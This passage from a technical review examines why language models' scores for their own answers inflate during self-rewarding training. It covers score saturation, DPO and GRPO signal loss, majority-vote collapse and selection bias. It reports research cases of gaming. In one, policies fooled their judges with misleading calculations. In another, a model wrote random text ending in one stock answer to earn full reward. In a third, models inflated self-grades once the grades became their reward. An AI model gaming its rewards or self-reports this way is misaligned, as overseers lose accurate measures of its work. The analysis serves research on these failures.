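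The training signal disappears when all the scores are equal. DPO then has no better and worse answer to pair, and every GRPO advantage is zero. If the model judged each answer from late in training only once, all seven would get a 5 about 61% of the time. Averaging eleven judgments per answer prevents most of these ties, but the resulting differences may be mostly noise.

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that create slides and interactive web pages for teaching. During slide training, the researchers added random jitter of ±0.03 to the advantages so that identical scores wouldn't reduce the update to zero. The jitter contains no information about which slide is better.

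Scores can also bunch below the top of the scale. When the researchers took all their slide descriptions from one generator, the descriptions became so uniform that the eight slides made from each one got similar scores. The policy fell below its starting level within 200 steps. Training recovered when they went back to using descriptions from several generators.

### When the gap stops growing

A score at the maximum can't rise, so the gap can stop growing even while the judge becomes more lenient. In this invented example, the judge gives each answer the score people would give it plus a bonus, with the total capped at 5. Each round, the bonus grows by a point and people's ratings rise by a quarter of a point.

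| Round | Bonus | People's scores | Self-assigned scores | Gap | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 0.50 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.75, 3.25, 3.75, 4.25 | 4.25, 4.75, 5, 5 | 1.25 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.25 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.25, 3.75, 4.25, 4.75 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |

The gap levels off in round 3 and shrinks in round 4, even though the judge still overrates answers. By round 4, the judge would give a perfect score to any answer that people rate 1.5 or higher. Once every self-assigned score is 5, the gap is 5 minus the external average, so it shrinks whenever the answers improve.

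The scale's maximum of 5 limits what we can learn from the average score in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The average was already above 4.7 after two of the four rounds, so it could rise by less than 0.3 points in the other two, however lenient the judge became.

A large gap can appear even when scores are well below the top of the scale. In *CogEvol*, the reward for 128 web pages averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings of the same pages averaged 0.25. *CogEvol* attributes the difference to the human rater giving low scores more often. The reward gave an automatic zero to 18 pages whose controls didn't work. Without those pages, the averages would be about 0.63 and 0.28, so the automatic zeros made the gap look smaller (0.29 instead of 0.35).

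### Judges outside the loop also saturate

The judge in *CogEvol* is a separate model that looks at screenshots, though it comes from the same Qwen3.8 family as the larger policy's base model. Its scores bunched near the top until the researchers rewrote its prompts to describe what each grade means. They tested the old and new prompts on the same pages, 500 from each of two models before reinforcement learning. This table shows the share of pages that scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

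| Quality | 4B model, old → new prompt | 27B model, old → new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 21% → 4% | 59% → 29% |
| Readability | 73% → 28% | 84% → 41% |
| Aesthetics | 67% → 6% | 92% → 47% |
| Following instructions | 40% → 4% | 94% → 52% |
| Teaching value | 30% → 4% | 89% → 59% |
| Scientific correctness | 75% → 11% | 97% → 65% |

The share of perfect scores changed even more, falling from 91% to 3% for the larger model on scientific correctness. Since the pages were the same, the old prompt must have caused much of the bunching at the top of the scale.

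Lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers also compared the judge's scores with human ratings of the 128 pages. Spearman's correlation rose from 0.672 with the old prompts to 0.741 with the new ones, so the new prompts did more than make the judge stricter. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used agreement with human ratings to choose among prompts. The pages also came from only eight prompts, and they were written by a weak model and a strong one, which makes them easier to rank than pages by a single model.

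*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme saturation with external judges that stayed frozen during training. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote four answers to each science question, and the judge checked them against a list of criteria. Some judges were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The generative judge wrote out its verdicts instead.

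The researchers examined eight groups of four answers per judge after 800 training steps. GPT-4o then scored each trained policy on 100 separate questions.

| Frozen judge | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 | Policy's GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
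| 8B generative judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe gave almost every answer a perfect reward. The policy trained on its rewards was the weakest of the three, but it still scored higher than the untrained model's 0.232. The probe's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.0005, so GRPO would turn differences in the fourth decimal place into full-sized advantages.

The 8B probe had been slightly more accurate than the 1.7B one on a fixed set of answers, so a test on fixed answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will still distinguish between the answers a policy writes during training. But eight groups per judge are a small sample, and other differences between the judges could also have affected the policies. The measurements were taken only at step 800, so they don't show whether the 8B probe's rewards were already near the maximum when training began.

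### What if the answers themselves become alike?

Preferred and rejected answers can also become so similar that training on their differences has little effect. Wang and colleagues had the model being trained judge its own answers, and used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge. They found that as the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold, the answers' internal representations (the lists of numbers a model uses to encode them) also became more similar.

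They argue that this similarity makes the DPO update vanish. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights, is:

gradient = −β × (1 − σ(r)) × (g_w − g_l)

Here g_w is the gradient of the log-probability of the preferred answer, and g_l is the same for the rejected answer. The term r is β × (log w − log l), as in the DPO loss. At the start of each round, r is 0 for every pair, so the factor 1 − σ(r) is 0.5 whether the answers are similar or not. Any early loss of signal must therefore come from g_w − g_l, and Wang and colleagues give this bound on its size:

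‖g_w − g_l‖ ≤ C × ‖h_w − h_l‖

The vectors h_w and h_l are the representations of the two answers. C is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the straight line between them. If the distance between the representations halves and C stays the same, the bound halves too.

The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the representation and that each answer corresponds to exactly one representation and vice versa. The second assumption can't hold literally, because there are infinitely more lists of real numbers than texts. The proof also uses a formula for continuous variables, but text consists of separate words. C is finite for each pair, but it differs between pairs and can grow as the model changes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the gradient shrinks from round to round. The experiment also measured the angle between representations (cosine similarity), while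 the bound uses the distance between them.

A simpler argument supports part of the conclusion. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If two answers begin with the same 80 words, those words contribute equally to g_w and g_l and cancel out, so only the text from the first difference onward affects the update.

The gradient evidently didn't vanish in this experiment, since win rates kept rising for most of the models. The bound also depends on the answers rather than their scores, so two very different answers that both score close to 5 can still produce a large update, though that update may favor the worse answer.

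### Has the judge reached its limit, or have the answers converged?

Bunched scores don't prove that the judge has become worse. If training has made all the answers good and similar, a fair judge should give them similar high scores. These observations would help to distinguish the two explanations:

| Test | If the judge no longer distinguishes answers | If the answers are good and alike |
|---|---|---|
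| The current judge rescores old answers of varied quality | Scores bunch near 5 | Scores spread out |
| People rate the current answers | Ratings vary or are low | Ratings are high and close together |
| An outside judge compares pairs of current answers in both orders | One answer often wins both times | Most comparisons are ties |
| The same judge uses a prompt with clearer grades | Scores spread out and agree better with people | Scores stay close together |

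The first test is the most direct because training can't have changed the old answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, scores for the starting model's answers moved toward 5. It is less certain whether the judge also lost much of its ability to rank them. Its agreement with GPT-4 on pairs fixed in advance didn't fall, but that figure leaves out pairs the judge scored equally, so the judge could produce more ties without lowering it.

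The *CogEvol* researchers carried out the fourth test, and its result pointed to the judge. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the policy trained with the 8B probe averaged only 0.506 from GPT-4o, so its answers weren't uniformly good. One answer contained repeated formatting fragments and scored 0.

Wang and colleagues' results fit the other explanation better. The gap between preferred and rejected answers also shrank when an outside judge scored them, and their representations became more alike. The policy improved more when the rejected answers could come from the round-0 model, which suggests that the self-judge could still recognize weaker answers when given some.

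But GPT-4o-mini used the same five-point scale as the self-judge. If both answers in a pair scored close to 5, the difference between their scores would have shrunk even if one answer remained clearly better. GPT-4o-mini's average scores would show how close the answers were to the maximum. Both explanations can be true, since a judge can become more lenient while the answers converge.

### Measures that work near the maximum

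The share of answers with a perfect score shows how much the scale's upper limit affects the average. In the four-round example, this share rises from 0% to 50% and then 100%, which is a sign that the later gaps are unreliable.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of lost training signal. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have the same reward, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. In the paper's example, six of eight answers have a reward of 0.8, and the other two have rewards of 0.6 and 0. The tie rate is 15 out of 28 pairs, or 54%, but the group isn't uniform and still provides a training signal. In the seven-answer example above, the tie rate rises from 0 to 6 out of 21 pairs, or 29%.

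Judges external to the policy produced fewer ties when they rated each criterion from 0 to 10 than when they gave true-or-false verdicts, in all eight settings tested. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings, yet seven of the eight policy comparisons favored training on the ratings. A finer scale can therefore make training more effective without making the judge more accurate, and a low tie rate isn't evidence of accuracy.

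Ties became more common when the judge assessed all criteria in one call. The uniformity rate rose in all eight settings, and the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, accepted more criteria.

The variance of scores within each prompt shows whether a judge still distinguishes answers, but some of that variance is noise. Judging the same answer repeatedly gives an estimate of the noise, which can then be subtracted. In the late round of the seven-answer example, the variance of the average scores is 0.0047, while the estimated noise alone would produce about 0.0057. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the judge still distinguishes the answers.

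Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because a judge can still pick the better of two excellent answers. Wu and colleagues suggest using comparisons or a more detailed scoring system. However, comparisons don't provide the average scores needed to calculate the gap, and a win rate against a fixed reference model can't exceed 100%. Researchers can delay reaching that limit by choosing a stronger reference model.

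Statistical models for capped data can estimate how far scores would have risen without the limit. The Tobit model, a common choice, assumes that each answer has an underlying score from a normal distribution and that any value above the maximum appears as the maximum. This invented example uses an underlying standard deviation of 0.8 points:

| Underlying average | Share of scores at 5 | Recorded average |
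|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 16% | 4.13 |
| 5.0 | 50% | 4.68 |
| 5.8 | 84% | 4.93 |

The underlying average rises by 0.8 points each time, but the recorded average rises by 0.55 and then 0.25. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution, especially when most scores are at the maximum. An ordered probit model is more suitable for whole-point scores because it treats each grade as a range of underlying values. Researchers should fit it to the individual judgments, since the scale caps each judgment before averaging. If people's ratings also bunch near the top, they need the same treatment.

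None of these models can recover the change between rounds 3 and 4 of the earlier example, where every self-assigned score is 5. To detect it, researchers would need both judges to score answers weak enough to get less than 5. For instance, an answer that people rate 1 out of 5 would get 3.5 from the round-3 judge and 4.5 from the round-4 judge.

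## How large does the gap become when answers can be checked?

In experiments where a model trains on its own verdicts and its answers are also scored against an answer key, the self-favoring gap ranges from slightly below zero to 74 percentage points. It is largest when most of the model's answers are wrong. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can push the gap even higher, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the full reward.

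### A 74-point gap on grade-school math

The 74-point gap comes from Zhou's experiment with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K. It then scores every answer from 0 to 1 and accepts those that get at least 0.5. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same question form a DPO pair.

Across three training runs, each evaluated on all 1,319 test questions, the average pass rate rose to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The standard deviation across runs was 1.6 points for the final pass rate and 0.5 points for accuracy. Zhou also continued training for five rounds, checking each on 128 test questions, but this didn't correct the error. The pass rate stayed near 90%, and accuracy changed by only 2.4 points, less than its standard deviation of 3.5.

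Zhou also ran the frozen-judge test on larger models. In this test, the untrained judge scores the wrong answers from before and after training. The table gives the results by model size for the 128 test questions. These questions are somewhat easier than the full set, so the 4B model's gap is 61 points here instead of 74.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers the frozen judge accepts, before → after | Pass rate after | Gap after |
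|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18% → 16% | not reported | 79% | 64 points |
| 4B | 31% → 30% | 65% → 89% | 91% | 61 points |
| 8B | 32% → 33% | 44% → 93% | 95% | 62 points |
| 14B | 42% → 39% | 60% → 89% | 92% | 53 points |

The change in the answers is enough to explain the 4B model's final pass rate, without the judge becoming more lenient. About 70% of the model's answers are wrong, and the frozen judge accepts 89% of those. If it also accepts 96.5% of the correct ones, the rate Zhou measured on the full test set, it passes 0.701 × 0.89 + 0.299 × 0.965 = 91% of all answers, which matches the table. In Wu and colleagues' meta-judge experiment, by contrast, the judge gave higher scores to answers that hadn't changed.

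Starting with a strict judge didn't prevent the gap. The 8B model initially accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but after training its frozen judge accepted the largest. Zhou proposes calculating a warning score before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. The 8B model had a lower risk score than the 14B model (0.30 compared with 0.35), but its final gap was nine points larger. The score may still distinguish between very different settings, but it doesn't rank these four models correctly.

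### What happens when the model can reason?

Zhou's main experiment suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou allowed reasoning, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 8.6 to 12.5 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that tests for common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative because the model rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

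| Setting, 4B model | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| Math, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

Fewer wrong answers explain most, but not all, of the difference between the first two rows. The gap reached 93% of its maximum with reasoning suppressed and 52% with reasoning allowed. The judge in the second row still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap can be small even with a judge like this, as long as the policy rarely makes mistakes. The second row comes from a single training run on altered versions of the GSM8K problems.

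The judge had little room to reason either, since Zhou limited its output to 256 tokens (fewer than about 200 words). Its prompt told it to solve the problem independently, but the number of wrong answers it accepted fell sharply only when it had to write its own answer first.

Accuracy can also be low when the model's reasoning isn't restricted. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for recent coding problems with its thinking mode on, then ran tests to check them. About 30% of the programs worked, but the model accepted about 58%, a gap of 27.5 points before any training. Zhou then sampled 16 programs per problem and chose one that the model accepted, if there was one. The gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of working programs rose only from 27% to 29%. The starting gap is 20 points here because this calculation also includes programs without a usable verdict. Selecting answers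 isn't the same as training on them, but the result suggests that a large gap can arise when a model reasons normally and the task is hard for it.

Difficult problems don't always produce a large gap. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, the 4B model answered 64% correctly with reasoning allowed. Its gap before training was 8.6 points.

### The answer key as the reward

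In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same training method and data but used the answer key to choose the DPO pairs. The gap changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. When the model's own verdicts chose the pairs, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Something about the self-assigned rewards, rather than DPO itself, must therefore have caused the inflation.

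Self-judging didn't improve accuracy, but perfect rewards in the control raised it by only three points, so the restricted answer format or the short training probably limited what the model could learn. The experiment is better evidence that self-judging inflates scores than that it prevents learning.

Scores don't always inflate, either. In three of the five Gemma runs, which all started from the same model, scores inflated and the gap grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63. In the other two, the gap shrank slightly. A single run could therefore have shown a change anywhere from −4 to +22 points. The effect was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, whose judge accepted only 13% of the model's wrong answers before training.

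### Rewarding wrong answers does more harm than missing right ones

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on synthetic arithmetic problems to test whether over-rewarding wrong answers or under-rewarding correct ones does more damage. They started with rewards from an answer key and added errors, controlling the amount and type of error separately.

More reward errors slowed training and lowered final accuracy, and enough of them made training collapse. When the researchers held total error constant, a larger share of over-reward made the final model less accurate. Under-reward weakens the push toward correct answers, while over-reward also pushes the model toward incorrect ones.

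Tan and colleagues found that errors in actual self-rewarding runs accumulated during training and shifted toward over-reward, which is more harmful than under-reward. They then used the answer key to correct some of the errors at every step of a run with majority votes as rewards.

| Errors corrected during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
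| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped about as much as correcting all the under-rewards. But this comparison overstates the difference per error, because a mistaken majority vote usually produces more over-rewards than under-rewards. The earlier test is fairer because it held the total error constant.

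GRPO, the training method in these runs, helps explain why correcting over-rewards works so well. When the majority answer is wrong, the correction sets its reward to zero. All the answers to that question then get the same reward, so the model learns only from questions where the majority is right. Correcting under-rewards instead gives the right answers a reward, but the wrong majority answer keeps its reward too.

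Tan and colleagues also compared self-judging with majority voting and answer-key training on several kinds of questions. The figures are average accuracy on test questions.

| Training questions | Model | Before | Self-judging | Majority vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.5% | 48.3% | 57.4% | 93.2% |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 41.7% | 48.4% | 70.2% |
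| Many subjects | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 56.4% |
| Competition math | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.7% | 13.4% | 33.0% | 38.9% |
| Math, mixed sources | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 10.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |

Self-judging improved the first three models and made the other two worse. In all five cases, it did worse than a simple majority vote, which in turn did worse than the answer key. The two models that got worse were tested on competition-level math, where accuracy was lowest to begin with. This fits Zhou's finding that low accuracy leaves more room for inflation, although the models and tasks also differ in other ways.

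Average accuracy can also rise while the model becomes able to solve fewer problems. Before training, the Qwen model solved 89.2% of arithmetic problems in at least one of 16 attempts. That share fell to 70.6% after self-judging and to 60.2% after majority voting. With voting, average accuracy was 57.4%, so the model usually got a problem right in nearly every attempt or in none. The self-favoring gap uses only the average, so it wouldn't reveal this loss.

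### When majority voting collapses

A majority vote can supply useful rewards for hundreds of training steps before it fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on three sets of math problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority among 32 answers to each question. They tested the model on separate competition problems. With each training set, peak accuracy was about twice the original model's, and early progress closely matched that of training with an answer key.

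On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Since all 32 answers agreed, they earned the maximum reward. The gap at that point is 1 minus the accuracy, and accuracy was low because few questions have that answer as their solution.

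He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall across five kinds of reward that need no answer key, including majority votes and several measures of the model's confidence. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from an answer key.) The researchers varied four training settings, including the number of answers per question, but nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewarding high-probability answers tended to make them very short, while rewarding low uncertainty often led the model to pad its text with repetition.

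He and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for majority voting. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, a full update changes the odds as follows:

new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

β again controls how close the model stays to its reference during training. If β is 1 and the model gives the majority answer 40% of the time, that share rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three full updates. Real updates raise it less. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right, so training makes the model more certain of it either way.

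But the proof explains the rising reward better than the falling accuracy, because it assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. If so, average accuracy on the training questions would approach the share of questions whose majority answer is correct, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers. Accuracy can collapse only if correct majority answers become wrong, as they did when the model began giving the same answer to every question.

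Experiments with fixed labels support this account. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and kept those labels throughout training. Training stayed stable, and the model did about as well as ordinary voting at its best. A single stock answer no longer earns the maximum reward, because the labels differ between questions. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

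Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With a small set, the model can become consistent by settling on an answer to each problem, without changing much overall.

A large gap on the training questions doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at other questions. In one test by He and colleagues, almost all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, so the model was earning rewards for mistakes, but its accuracy on a separate competition test still improved. Researchers therefore need to test the model on questions outside the training set to tell whether it is improving.

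That check can be small. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and could use them to stop training close to peak performance on all their test sets.

### Agents that score their own steps

Agents that act in a game or on a computer can be checked after each step or at the end of a task. In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI and Google play seven text-based games. With each move, the model predicted the reward it would earn, while a program recorded the actual reward without showing it to the model. They collected 116,117 moves.

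The next table compares how often the models predicted a reward with how often they got one. The last column shows the self-favoring gap when each move counts only as rewarded or not.

| Game | Expected a reward but got none | Got a reward without expecting it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 29.1% | 4.4% | +24.7 points |
| Chess | 36.5% | 13.9% | +22.6 points |
| Nullify | 17.0% | 0.4% | +16.6 points |
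| Tetris | 15.1% | 0.2% | +14.9 points |
| Snake | 11.0% | 1.1% | +9.9 points |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 3.2% | 8.7% | −5.5 points |
| Minesweeper | 6.2% | 11.8% | −5.6 points |

The gap was largest where the models couldn't easily predict the result of a move. In Trust Evolution, the result depends on an opponent's hidden strategy, and this version of Chess requires the model to work out the exact positions of many pieces. In Snake or Tetris, much of the effect of a move is visible on the board.

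These models kept records of earlier games, but their weights didn't change, so the table shows the size of the gap but not how it changes during training. The accuracy of a model's self-scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how much its play improved at the next test.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own moves, using the ratings it gave them. Its score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as high as 30, while its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there. Training helped most in the game where the other models had overrated their moves the most, and clearly hurt performance in one where they had underrated them. Shi and colleagues don't report how Qwen3-8B's own ratings compared with the actual rewards, so the effects of training may be unrelated to the rating errors seen in the other models.

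The gap can also grow when a separate model does the judging. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares separate judge models for training an agent to use computer applications, with a rule-based program checking the same attempts. Over 75 steps with a judge called CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the program's by only 5.1, so the gap grew by 25 points. With the SeekJudge method, the judge's pass rate rose by 13.7 points and the program's by 9.5. A third judge, OS-Themis, was stricter than the program throughout, but its gap still moved from −16.9 to −13.9 points, which shows that a judge can become easier to satisfy during training while still underrating the agent.

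### When do a model's own verdicts work?

Simonds and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that self-judging can work without reference answers. In their Countdown puzzles, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, for example, (7 × 3) − 2 works. Such an expression takes some searching to find but only a little arithmetic to check. Using a frozen copy of Qwen2.5 7B as the judge improved performance by about 20%, as much as using a program that checked the answers exactly.

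That result depended on the judge's prompt. The researchers tried four versions, and all of them rejected nearly every wrong answer early in training. Under three of them, the policy later found ways to fool the judge, including misleading calculations, and its self-assigned reward diverged from its true reward. This did not happen with the most explicit prompt. The gap could therefore grow even with an easily checked task and a fixed judge.

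Simonds and colleagues also tested the loop on simple integrals, where the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The model's initial accuracy was 54% after allowing for formatting errors. Those error rates imply a gap of 0.46 × 0.10 − 0.54 × 0.10, or about −1 point. Even at an accuracy of 20%, as in Zhou's experiment, the gap would be only 6 points with this judge. Low accuracy leads to a large gap only if the judge also accepts many wrong answers.

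The judge's false-positive rate on the integrals increased gradually during training, but accuracy continued to improve. The model's self-assigned rewards rose more slowly than its test score, which would mean the gap shrank. Some of that difference probably came from formatting. The checking program initially rejected correct answers in the wrong format, so the test score could rise as the model learned the format.

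For harder integrals from an MIT competition, the model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score leveled off at 43%, which Simonds and colleagues describe as an 8% improvement. They suspect that the fixed judge prevented further improvement. In another run, GPT-4o judged a stronger version of Qwen, which improved from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42% on the problems. A judge doesn't have to be better at solving problems than the model it judges if it can check the solutions.

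Confidence can also work as a reward, at least for a while. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* describes Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident in its own text, and reports that it matches GRPO on math benchmarks. Tan and colleagues got weaker results when they ran Intuitor themselves. It raised accuracy on competition math from 25.7% to 33.7%, compared with 38.9% for training with the answer key. On arithmetic, Intuitor reached 60.4%, compared with 93.2% with the answer key.

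In work by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models checked their own Countdown answers, and this worked better than rewarding confidence. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered. The share of correct solutions rose throughout, so a temporary increase in judging errors doesn't always lead to collapse. Models already trained to follow instructions started out better at this task and were less sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt.

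## Why do a model's scores for its own answers inflate?

A model's scores for its own answers can exceed their quality for at least four reasons, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Selection: the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high | The same judge scores the chosen answers again |
| Overconfidence: the model already overrated its answers before training | Researchers measure the gap at round 0 |
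| Shared mistakes: the judge overlooks the errors that the writer makes | The judge commits to its own answer first |
| Rewarded grades: training makes high grades themselves more likely | Researchers compare a run in which the reward ignores the grade |

More than one of these can be at work in the same loop.

### The highest of several scores is usually too high

If a model writes seven answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if the judge's errors average out to zero. An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge happened to overrate it, and usually both contribute.

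To calculate the excess, treat each score as quality plus noise, and assume that the two are independent and normally distributed. The variance of the scores is then the quality variance plus the noise variance. The highest of seven normally distributed values is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score leads the average by 1.35 × total standard deviation. Noise accounts for part of this lead, in proportion to its share of the variance:

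excess = 1.35 × total standard deviation × (noise variance / total variance)
= 1.35 × noise variance / total standard deviation

If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the top answer's score exceeds its true quality by an average of 1.35 × 0.25 / 0.71 = 0.48 points. With an average quality of 3.5, the top answer scores about 4.46, but its true quality averages 3.98.

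Scoring the chosen answer again removes the excess. The new noise did not affect the choice, so it averages zero, and the new score averages 3.98. The drop from the first score to the second estimates the excess. Averaging the scores of all seven answers also avoids the problem, because the low-scoring answers are underrated as much as the high-scoring ones are overrated.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and separates noise that changes with each judgment from the judge's persistent bias. Scoring an answer again removes only the noise. If half the error variance in the example came from lasting misjudgments of particular answers, a second score would still be 0.24 points too high.

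The size of the excess depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the answers differ:

| Seven answers per prompt | Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment per answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average of eleven judgments per answer | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One judgment, answers half as varied | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One judgment, equally good answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

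Wu and colleagues averaged up to eleven judgments per answer, which would remove most of the excess if the noise in each judgment were independent. The third row matters for drift because only a constant excess cancels out when researchers subtract the gap at round 0. The excess grows if the answers become more alike, as they did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In this example, the self-favoring gap of the top-scoring answers would grow by 0.12 points even if the judge did not change.

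Selection can inflate scores even when the grades come from an answer key. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as grade-school math. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 separate questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

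Simple noise inflates the scores of the chosen answers without making those answers worse than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the measured reward. In its experiments, true quality eventually fell, so there must have been another cause.

The noise in a judge's scores may depend on the quality of the answer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if a judge's errors vary most for poor answers, choosing the top-scoring answer from a very large number can give a worse result than choosing at random. The formula above assumes that scores are equally noisy for good and bad answers, so it may be far off for a judge whose scores are noisier for bad ones.

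Random noise in the scores also harms training less than consistent misjudgments do, because it favors a different kind of answer each time, so the policy can't learn much from it.

### Overconfidence and rewarded grades

A model may overrate its answers before it has trained on any of its own scores. The gap at round 0 measures this directly. *Beyond the Surface* calculates the same kind of gap for models outside any training loop by subtracting reference judgments from a judge's scores for its own responses.

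A model can have a negative self-favoring gap, meaning it scores its own work lower than outside judges do, and still favor itself in a ranking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations, including their own. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did. Anthropic's Opus also ranked its own higher, but it scored them lower than the outside judges did. It evidently scored the other models' conversations even more strictly.

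Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, designed an experiment that separates overconfidence from the effect of rewarding high grades. (Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
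| Control | No | Measured quality |
| Honest | Yes | Measured quality |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so they differ only in whether the grade determines the reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarized news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 steps and cycled through 100 examples. The training method, REINFORCE, makes an output more likely when its reward is above a running average. In the Selfgrade condition, the output includes the grade, so training directly reinforces high grades.

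On summarization, when the model's grade for its own answer was the reward, the average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward ignored the grade, the difference was about 0.55. Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as overconfidence the models had before training. But that figure comes from a training run, so the untrained models' grades would be more direct evidence.

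The 0.37 difference between the two conditions is the effect of rewarding the grade. It comes partly from higher grades and partly from worse summaries. Measured quality was about 0.05 with the grade as the reward and about 0.20 in the control condition. If quality was also about 0.20 in the Honest condition, the average grade rose from 0.75 to 0.97, which would account for 0.22 of the difference. Worse summaries would account for the other 0.15.

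The 0.55 gap is hard to interpret because Africa and Ting measured the quality of summaries with ROUGE, which compares their wording with that of a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can get a low score. Even the control model, which trained on ROUGE directly, reached only about 0.20, which doesn't mean its summaries deserved a grade of 0.20. If a decent summary had a ROUGE score of 0.20, a model that graded it 0.75 would appear to overrate it by 0.55. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both use the same measure.

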